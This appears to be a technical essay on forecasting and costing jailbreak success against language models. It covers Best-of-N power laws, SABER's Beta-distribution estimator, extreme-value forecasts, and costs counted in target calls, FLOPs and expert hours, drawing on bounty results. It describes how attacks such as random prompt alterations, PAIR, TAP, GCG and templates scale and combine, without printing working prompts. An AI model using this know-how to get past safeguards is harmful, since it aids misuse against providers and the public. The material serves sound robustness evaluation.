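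Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found a regularity of this kind in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to a request, for example to its capital letters, and submits altered versions one at a time until a response counts as harmful or N attempts have failed. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later changes. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests. The ASR against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was 0.6 per cent when each unaltered request was submitted once. With altered requests, it was 41 per cent after 100 attempts and 78 per cent after 10,000. Against a Llama 3 model trained with the Circuit Breakers defence, the ASR was 52 per cent after 10,000 attempts.

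Repetition alone does not explain these figures, because after 500 attempts on three models, the ASR was between 3.5 and 22 times as high with altered requests as with the unaltered request. But the altered versions that worked were unreliable, producing a harmful response only about 30 per cent of the time when Hughes and colleagues resubmitted them.

On most models the ASR followed a simple curve,

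$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b},$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs. A defence might lower the whole curve or change its slope, and the slope matters more if attackers can make many attempts. In *best of n jailbreaking*, a forum post about the paper, one of the researchers expected filters on a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly.

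### A mixture of easy and hard requests

This curve falls as a power of the number of attempts, $N$. But if each attempt at a single request succeeds with the same probability $p$, the chance that the request is still unbroken after $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the variation in $p$ between requests. The table gives the chance that each of three requests with very different values of $p$ is still unbroken.

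| Success per attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Average | 75% | 42% | 12% | 0.002% |

Each row drops quickly once it starts, but the rows start at different times, so the average declines slowly up to 1,000 attempts. With many requests and a wide enough spread of difficulty, the slow decline can continue for much longer.

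Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a method for predicting ASRs, called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ for values of $p$ between 0 and 1. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are almost unbreakable, and a small $\beta$ means that many break almost every time. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the expected share of unbroken requests:

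$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The power $N^{-\alpha}$ arises because the requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with $p$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$, and putting $x = 1/N$ gives $N^{-\alpha}$. When the ASR is close to 100 per cent, this curve is nearly the same as the one Hughes and colleagues fitted. Researchers had already used Beta distributions this way for repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, for example in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024).

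To fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes. If a request succeeds $k$ times out of $n$, the probability of that count is

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\,n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(u,v)=\frac{\Gamma(u)\Gamma(v)}{\Gamma(u+v)}.$$

SABER chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts for all requests together as probable as possible.

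A simpler method estimates each request's success probability as $k/n$ and calculates $1-(1-k/n)^N$. This can underestimate the risk from hard requests. If a request has $p = 0.003$, there is a 74 per cent chance that all 100 attempts will fail, and the simple method would then predict that it will never succeed. Yet it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. SABER treats zero successes in 100 attempts as evidence only that $p$ is small.

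### Two defences that change places

The tester has already measured ASR@$n$, so there is no need to calculate the constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the formula for $N$ attempts by the formula for $n$ removes it and gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose that defence A has an ASR@100 of 30 per cent and $\alpha = 0.2$, while defence B has an ASR@100 of 20 per cent and $\alpha = 0.5$. B looks better after 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts the predictions are

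$$1-0.7\times 0.01^{0.2} = 0.72 \ \text{ for A}, \qquad 1-0.8\times 0.01^{0.5} = 0.92 \ \text{ for B}.$$

The curves cross at about 156 attempts, and beyond that A is better. Reaching an ASR of 95 per cent would take about 26,000 attempts per request against B and about 54 million against A. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but by their own formulas it grows slowly.

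Small errors in $\alpha$ matter more the further one extrapolates. If each $\alpha$ could be off by 0.1, the prediction for A would range from 56 to 82 per cent and the prediction for B from 87 to 95 per cent. The prediction for B stays above the prediction for A in this example, but it might not if the two $\alpha$s were closer.

Reversals also occur in measured data. Feng and colleagues ran the random-change attack on two undefended models, with a HarmBench classifier as the judge. The ASR@1 figures below are the averages of the fitted Beta distributions, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

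| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | ASR@1, from the fit | ASR@1000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 97.6% |

Llama is about three times as safe against a single attempt, but it has fewer requests that are extremely hard to break. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. Under a second judge, Llama again does much better on one attempt, but the two models' ASRs are nearly equal after 1,000 attempts, at 88.0 and 88.6 per cent.

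### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For every combination they collected 10,000 responses to each of the 159 HarmBench requests and used them to calculate the true ASR@1000. They then gave SABER a random 100 of those responses per request and compared its prediction with the true value, repeating this five times.

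The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Both figures come from the paper's abstract. The errors in its results table also average 1.66, but the introduction gives the average as 1.25. The prediction was too low for nine of the 12 combinations, so a tester who relies on it is more likely to overestimate a defence than underestimate it.

The error of 1.66 points is small partly because the true ASR@1000 was above 85 per cent in ten of the 12 cases, which left little room for large errors. The errors are larger relative to the share of requests left unbroken. For GPT-4.1-mini in the table above, SABER predicted an ASR of 89.4 per cent instead of 92.6, which means it predicted that 10.6 per cent of requests would remain unbroken when only 7.4 per cent did. The test also covers only a tenfold extrapolation, whereas the example with A and B extrapolates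 a hundredfold.

In Feng and colleagues' statistical tests, the Beta distribution fit adequately for nine of the 12 combinations, clearly failed for two and was borderline for one. The borderline case had the largest prediction error, 6.05 points, while the two clear failures had errors of 0.50 and 2.29 points, so a poor fit doesn't reliably indicate a poor prediction.

A tester with a limited budget also has to choose between testing more requests and making more attempts at each. With about 800 responses in total, the average error was 2.98 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, 3.46 for 40 requests with 20 attempts, and 3.42 for 159 requests with five. A simulation by Feng and colleagues also put the best number of attempts near ten, if enough requests are available. When a test set is too small for that, as most are, they recommend using every request and putting the rest of the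 budget into more attempts at each.

### The hardest requests

At large $N$, the attack success rate depends almost entirely on the few requests with the smallest success probabilities, and 100 attempts give little information about those. If a request has $p = 0.0001$, all 100 attempts will fail 99 per cent of the time, making it look the same as an unbreakable request. Over 10,000 attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.

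In SABER's basic form, every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never break, so the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. If 30 per cent of requests are unbreakable under defence B and the other 70 per cent follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.5$, B's ASR@100 can still be 20 per cent, but its ASR@10,000 is 65 per cent instead of 92. That is below A's predicted 72 per cent, so the ranking of the two defences no longer reverses. A rule that blocks certain outputs entirely could make some requests unbreakable, but a defence that only makes the model more reluctant probably wouldn't. Knowing how a defence works may therefore help more than another hundred attempts in judging whether any requests are unbreakable.

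Even if every request can break, the exponent may not be constant. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts a theorem from Schaeffer and colleagues showing that the unbroken share falls as a fixed power of $N$ if the density of success probabilities $p$ near zero is a power of $p$, as it is for the Beta distribution. If extremely small probabilities are rare enough, the unbroken share falls faster than any fixed power of $N$.

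*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports evidence for a faster fall. Biroli attacked small open models with 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. On two of the models he made 10,000 attempts at each request. Between 2 attempts and a few hundred, the exponent rose from 0.1 to above 2, with no sign of levelling off. His statistical model assumes that the logarithm of the success probability roughly follows a bell curve, which makes nearly unbreakable requests rarer than SABER's Beta distribution does. He fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts and used them to predict the unbroken share after that. His predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and SABER's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

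If the exponent usually rises in this way, SABER will tend to predict too many survivors, which might explain why most of its predicted ASRs were too low. Biroli's curve kept its advantage when he used a stricter judge and when he predicted results for requests he had left out of the fit. But his curve has five parameters and SABER's has two, and he tested the extrapolation on only two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown which curve is better for the large models that companies deploy.

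Biroli also explains a sudden exponential drop that other researchers had reported at large $N$. Once every request but the hardest has broken, the unbroken share is that request's chance of survival divided by the number of requests. This is why the average in the table of three requests falls from 12 per cent at 1,000 attempts to almost nothing at 10,000. On one of Biroli's models, under the more lenient judge, the drop began after only about 100 attempts, even with 400 requests. It came later when he used larger subsets of the requests. The drop therefore depends more on the size of the test set than on the model, and testers should not read it as a weakness of the defence.

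### Repetition, learning and blocked accounts

SABER treats each attempt as a fresh draw of everything that varies, including the altered prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict. An attacker might instead alter a request once and collect ten responses to the same version. If one version in ten always works and the others never do, a single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Trying ten different versions succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time, but collecting ten responses to one version still succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Biroli found that the first few extra responses to the same version are about as useful as extra versions, and later ones are less useful. Two ASR@100 figures are therefore hard to compare if one counts 100 versions and the other counts ten versions with ten responses each.

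An attacker who learns from failures violates the assumption more seriously. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each response, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Neither SABER nor Biroli's model is designed for such attackers. SABER could be applied to independent runs of PAIR, counting each run as one attempt, but not to the rounds within a run.

Attackers can also switch methods. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a long prefix containing examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The prefix alone had an ASR of only 6.3 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to the random changes cut the number of attempts needed for an ASR of 74 per cent from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the random changes alone would have been accurate for that attack, but would have greatly overestimated how many attempts the model could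 withstand from an attacker who added the prefix.

Blocked accounts push the other way. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the provider blocks the account after a failed attempt with probability $d$. The chance of success before the account is blocked is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

Blocking accounts protects requests that are hard to break much more than easy ones. With $d = 0.01$, an account lasts about 100 attempts on average if none succeeds. A request with $p = 0.05$ still breaks 84 per cent of the time before the account is blocked. One with $p = 0.001$ breaks only 9 per cent of the time, although 10,000 unrestricted attempts would almost certainly break it.

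It can also determine which defence is better. If a provider can limit attackers to 100 attempts per request, B is better in the earlier example, with an ASR of 20 per cent against A's 30 per cent. If attackers can open 100 new accounts and reach 10,000 attempts, A is better.

### Reading results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The same reasoning applies to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Suppose that a card reports prompt-injection success rates of 5, 20 and 40 per cent after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The unbroken shares are 95, 80 and 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase in attempts gives an estimate of the exponent:

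$$\log_{10}\frac{95}{80} = 0.07, \qquad \log_{10}\frac{80}{60} = 0.12.$$

The exponent is rising. The ASR after 1,000 attempts would be 55 per cent if the exponent stayed at its latest value, and higher if it kept rising. The ASR after one attempt is not enough to predict this.

Three figures also show whether the ranking of two models changes with the number of attempts, as long as both models faced the same attacker on the same cases. This is easiest to ensure within one developer's card, for example when it compares a new model with its predecessor, or the same model with and without a filter. Cards from two companies may both report success after 100 attempts, but one might count 100 random variations and the other 100 rounds by an attacker that adapts. If a card doesn't explain how the attempts depend on each other, readers can't tell which extrapolation applies, if any.

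### Succeeding every time

ASR@N suits an attacker who needs a piece of information only once. Someone who wants to share a jailbreak with others, or to use it repeatedly, needs it to work consistently. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a success only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the two measures are

$$\text{at least once: } 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big], \qquad \text{every time: } \mathbb{E}\big[p^k\big].$$

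As $k$ grows, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds rises towards the share of requests that can be broken at all, and the probability that all $k$ succeed falls towards the share that break every time. Under a Beta distribution, the second probability is approximately proportional to $k^{-\beta}$ for large $k$, so $\beta$ determines how fast it falls, just as $\alpha$ determines how fast ASR@N approaches its limit.

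Which of two attacks looks stronger can depend on the measure. Feng and colleagues tested ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, their fitted distribution for it has $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 0.44$, so on most requests the attack succeeds either nearly every time or hardly ever. Ten attempts in a row would all succeed on about 9 per cent of requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for the random-change attack on the same model. But after 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded at least once on 92.6 per cent of requests, and ADV-LLM on 75.2 per cent. A defence meant to stop people sharing reliable jailbreaks should therefore concentrate on ADV-LLM, while one meant to stop attackers who try many times should concentrate on the random changes.

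In the experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, most of the inconsistency came from the judge. They ran four attacks, including Best-of-N and PAIR, on five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in every set-up. For PAIR it fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The judge was a language model whose verdicts were partly random, and when they removed this randomness, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as requiring one. The drop therefore measures variation in the judge's verdicts rather than failures of the jailbreak. The ranking of the attacks (PAIR, then TAP, then Best-of-N) stayed the same. It is unclear how much data these figures are based on, because the paper mentions ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

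### Forecasting the worst of many different queries

The predictions so far concern repeated attempts at a fixed set of requests. A deployed model also receives a huge number of different queries, and the developer may want to know how dangerous the worst will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from far fewer test queries.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This can be measured even for queries that appear to fail. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a single response will almost certainly look safe, but the elicitation probability is still 0.0001. The method compares the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to estimate how fast they rise with the number of queries.

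It relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as the elicitation probability $p$ rises. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Under the Gumbel pattern,

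$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $a$ is negative, so the score rises in a straight line with $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst query in a million would succeed about 6 or 7 per cent of the time, although no query in a test of 1,000 would have looked dangerous.

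Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute it directly without collecting responses. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

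A smaller experiment measured elicitation probabilities from Claude 3.5 Haiku's actual responses. The average error was 17 percentage points, and in three cases out of four the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 per cent.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or when attackers adapt to the model. A new defence is likely to make attackers adapt, so a forecast from queries collected before its release could underestimate attack success.

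The paper also tests whether such forecasts can rank two options. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and had to predict which would find the query with the higher elicitation probability. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the more common winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79 per cent. The test compared attackers, but defences would probably be no easier to rank. Forecasts of this accuracy could easily put two defences in the wrong order even if the worst query was ten times less likely to succeed against one than against the other.

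## Measuring what it costs to break a model

Counting attempts is a poor measure of effort when attacks differ. One attempt by Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request, takes little more computation than generating the model's response. One step of GCG can require running the model over a hundred times, and a human expert may think for an hour between two prompts. Researchers have therefore tried other units, mainly calls to the target model, computation and hours of human work. The same defence can take a lot of effort to break by one of these measures and little by another.

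### Target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 jailbreaks under the same budget of target calls, where one call is one response generated by the model under attack. Refusals, blocked responses and responses collected while an attack warms up all count, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. The attack on a request stops at its first success or after $B$ calls. Plotting ASR@$B$, the attack success rate within $B$ calls, for every budget up to 100 shows how quickly each attack succeeds.

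The effort needed to break a model is measured in calls to it because every attack on a closed model has to make them, whereas only some attacks use a second model or gradients. Providers also limit calls and suspend accounts that make suspicious ones. Anyone can count calls, but outsiders can't know how much computation a closed model uses.

Of the 11 attacks, three use handwritten templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven use a language model to write prompts. These seven include PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each response, and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which explores several lines of prompts at once. In this test, TAP began with three prompts, wrote three variations of each, and kept at most ten of the most promising for the next round.

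On Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP had an ASR of 60.5 per cent after five calls and Best-of-N 43.5 per cent. After 100 calls Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0 per cent against TAP's 91.5. That final gap is only nine requests, but the same reversal appears in the averages over five models on a second test set, JailbreakBench:

| Target calls | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
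| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The averages hide large differences between models. After 100 calls on HarmBench, TAP had an ASR of 85.0 per cent on GPT-4o and 22.5 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. Best-of-N had an ASR of 54.5 per cent on GPT-4o and 71.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. Even with equal budgets, GPT-4o is therefore safer than GPT-OSS-120B against Best-of-N but less safe against TAP.

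Counting only target calls also leaves out the attacker's own work. He et al. recorded how often each attack called its attacking model, and compared the attacks at the smallest budget that gave an attack success rate of 60 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call per request but averaged 17.46 attacker calls, because it rewrites each prompt until a filter accepts it and only then contacts the target. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged 7.14 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is the bigger threat if the provider blocks accounts quickly, while PAIR better suits an attacker with unlimited access to the target but little computing power.

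Neither the count of target calls nor the count of attacker calls includes the work of inventing an attack. A single handwritten template had an ASR of 62 per cent on the same model after one target call and no attacker calls, but only because somebody had already written and tested it. He et al. acknowledge this omission, and also that counting calls ignores the length of prompts and the price per call.

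### Computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. Processing or writing $L$ tokens (word fragments) with a model of $N$ parameters takes roughly

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. A response of 250 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore costs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. Computing a gradient costs about twice as much as running the model forward on the same text.

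The comparison covers three attacks. JailBroken uses the least compute. It picks one of eight templates at random, so each step requires one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR also runs an attacking model. GCG adds a gradient computation and a trial of 128 candidate suffixes, which on an 8-billion-parameter model comes to about 210 TFLOPs per step, some 50 times the compute needed for the response itself.

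For each attack they plotted a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests broken against the average computation used per request. They summarised the curve by the computation at which the ASR first reaches 50 per cent and by average efficiency, which they define as the area under the curve divided by the computation used at the largest budget. That ratio is an average ASR and has no unit, but they report it in risk per TFLOP, so they presumably divided by computation a second time. A higher figure means that the attack achieves, on average, a higher ASR for the same computation.

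The absolute figures may be unreliable. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per verdict, so by the formula one verdict takes about 32 TFLOPs. But the published figure for reaching 50 per cent with templates is as low as 8.2 TFLOPs, which is hard to reconcile with even one verdict per request.

Counting the judge's computation also affects comparisons between attacks. When the target grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the computation needed for a 50 per cent ASR rose 20-fold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much better against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. But a response from the smallest model should use only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so nearly all the computation in a template attack on it comes from the judge, which stays the same size. An attacker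 who read the responses personally would save that computation, and would probably find that the computation for a template attack rose by a larger factor as the target grew.

### Safety training under three attacks

The SafeRL version of Qwen3-4B was given extra reinforcement learning to make it refuse harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both this version and the original on 200 HarmBench requests, allowing each attack ten steps per request. Computation is in TFLOPs, and efficiency is in thousandths of risk per TFLOP.

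| Attack | Model | ASR | Computation to 50% ASR | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 36% | not reached | 0.9 |
| GCG | SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-4B | 98% | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| PAIR | SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 | 7.6 |
| Templates | Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Templates | SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 16.0 |

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that the safety training had done harm, one who used only PAIR that it had helped, and one who used only templates that it had barely changed the ASR. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to SafeRL's training on natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. The PAIR result also depends on the compute budget, since the original model was more robust at low budgets and SafeRL at higher ones.

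An attacker who is free to choose would look for the attack that needs the least compute. For both models that is the template attack, and safety training raised the compute it needs from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, about 16 per cent. An attacker who cared only about success within ten steps would use PAIR on the original model, for an ASR of 98 per cent, and templates on SafeRL, for 83 per cent. So the training helped a little against an attacker who can choose among these three attacks, despite the result under GCG.

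Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, testing 1,280 candidate suffixes, about half a per cent of the number in a run with default settings. "Not reached" therefore means only that ten steps weren't enough, and a full run might succeed on most requests for both models.

The results are more consistent for Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

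| Stage | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, templates | Lowest computation to 50% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 TFLOPs |
| SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

The stages rank in the same order under all three attacks, with SFT the most robust, although DPO and RLVR are nearly equal under GCG. The later stages made the model easier to break. The least computation that any of the attacks needed to reach a 50 per cent ASR was about half as much for the final model as for the SFT model. A developer who tested only the final model would not know that an earlier version had been more robust. However, the experiment did not measure utility, so we can't tell whether the SFT model would be better to release.

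An average over requests can also hide a category of harm that takes much less computation to attack. With templates, the computation needed to reach 50 per cent on SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories, from cybercrime, which needed the least, to harassment, which needed the most.

### Expert hours

The strongest attacks on deployed systems often come from people, and counting calls or FLOPs doesn't measure their effort. Testers have therefore recorded how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden requests. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes tests of two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. By then the institute had found a universal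 jailbreak for every system it had tested.

These times vary widely with the kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times for recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", partly because his team develops better methods each time defences improve. Seven hours of work by the team today may therefore indicate a stronger defence than seven hours a year earlier.

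Developers have also paid outsiders to search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a defence that uses separate models to block harmful content according to a written list of rules. In the first bounty, which offered up to $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the defence. Four got through all eight questions, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

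*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later versions of these classifiers, again using bounties and eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
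|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | none |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | none |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounty for the last two systems, raising the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replacing four of the questions and giving participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the search more effective, which would favour the earlier systems in the comparison.

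The only vulnerability found in the production version took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break, so this comparison favours systems with fewer discoveries.

### Searches that end without a break

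If a participant searches for 40 hours and gives up without breaking the defence, the result shows only that breaking it would have taken them more than 40 hours. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving it out, or treating it as a break at 40 hours, makes the defence look weaker than it is.

Suppose that five experts attack each of two defences:

| | Broke it after | Gave up after |
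|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 4, 6 and 10 hours | 20 and 20 hours |
| Defence B | 5 and 7 hours | 40, 40 and 40 hours |

Three of the five experts broke A within 10 hours, while only two broke B within 40. The median time is therefore 10 hours for A and more than 40 for B. B looks slightly weaker if only successful searches are averaged, since those took 6.7 hours for A and 6 hours for B.

To use all the hours, one can assume that breaks occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. A search that succeeds after $t$ hours then has likelihood $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, and one that ends without success has likelihood $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $d$ breaks in $T$ hours of searching altogether, the product is

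$$\lambda^d e^{-\lambda T},$$

which is largest when $\lambda = d/T$. The estimated average time to a break is $T/d$, or $60/3 = 20$ hours for A and $132/2 = 66$ hours for B.

If nobody succeeds, $d$ is zero and the data give only a lower limit on the time. The rule of three again gives this limit, with hours in place of trials. The production version of the classifiers went an estimated 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so the average time to find one would be at least about 580 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic's two earlier results appear compatible under the same model. If one universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, as the demo suggests, there is a 44 per cent chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The first bounty therefore doesn't show that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the demo.

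However, a constant rate treats a thousand people searching for an hour each the same as one person searching for a thousand hours. Finding a jailbreak usually requires learning how the defence behaves, so long searches are likely to find more per hour. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the first bounty and 11 in the demo. Universal jailbreaks took 27 to 100 hours in the later bounties, so many of these participants may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one.

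The limit also applies only to people like those who searched. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

Censoring affects the other units too. He et al. report the average number of target calls per request, counting every unbroken request as 100 calls, the whole budget. For Best-of-N on GPT-4o the average is 64.2, but 45.5 per cent of requests remained unbroken. The broken ones took about 34 calls each on average. The others would have taken more than 100, if they could be broken at all, so 64.2 is a lower bound on the average number needed.

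### The first break and later ones

Once somebody has found a jailbreak, other people may be able to reuse it with almost no effort. The AI Security Institute's 40-fold increase partly reflects this. In the 10-minute test the expert applied an attack that was already public, whereas the 7-hour test required a new one. Comparing the time taken to reuse one attack with the time taken to discover another doesn't by itself show how much harder discovery had become. But known attacks failed on the second system, which is an improvement because many would-be attackers can only copy existing attacks.

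Reusing a jailbreak can change which defence takes longer to break. Suppose that defence A takes 100 hours to break, after which the same jailbreak works for every request, while defence B takes 2 hours for each new request. B takes less time if the attacker has fewer than 50 requests, and A takes less time if they have more. If the attacker publishes the jailbreak for A, everyone else can use it without spending the 100 hours.

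A developer can limit the reuse of a jailbreak by repairing the defence. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the demo so that participants could study them, but says that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the defence when it found a weakness. If each jailbreak for A works for only ten requests before a repair, and each new one takes another 100 hours to find, an attacker spends 10 hours per request on A, which is again more than on B. Developers can't make such repairs to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

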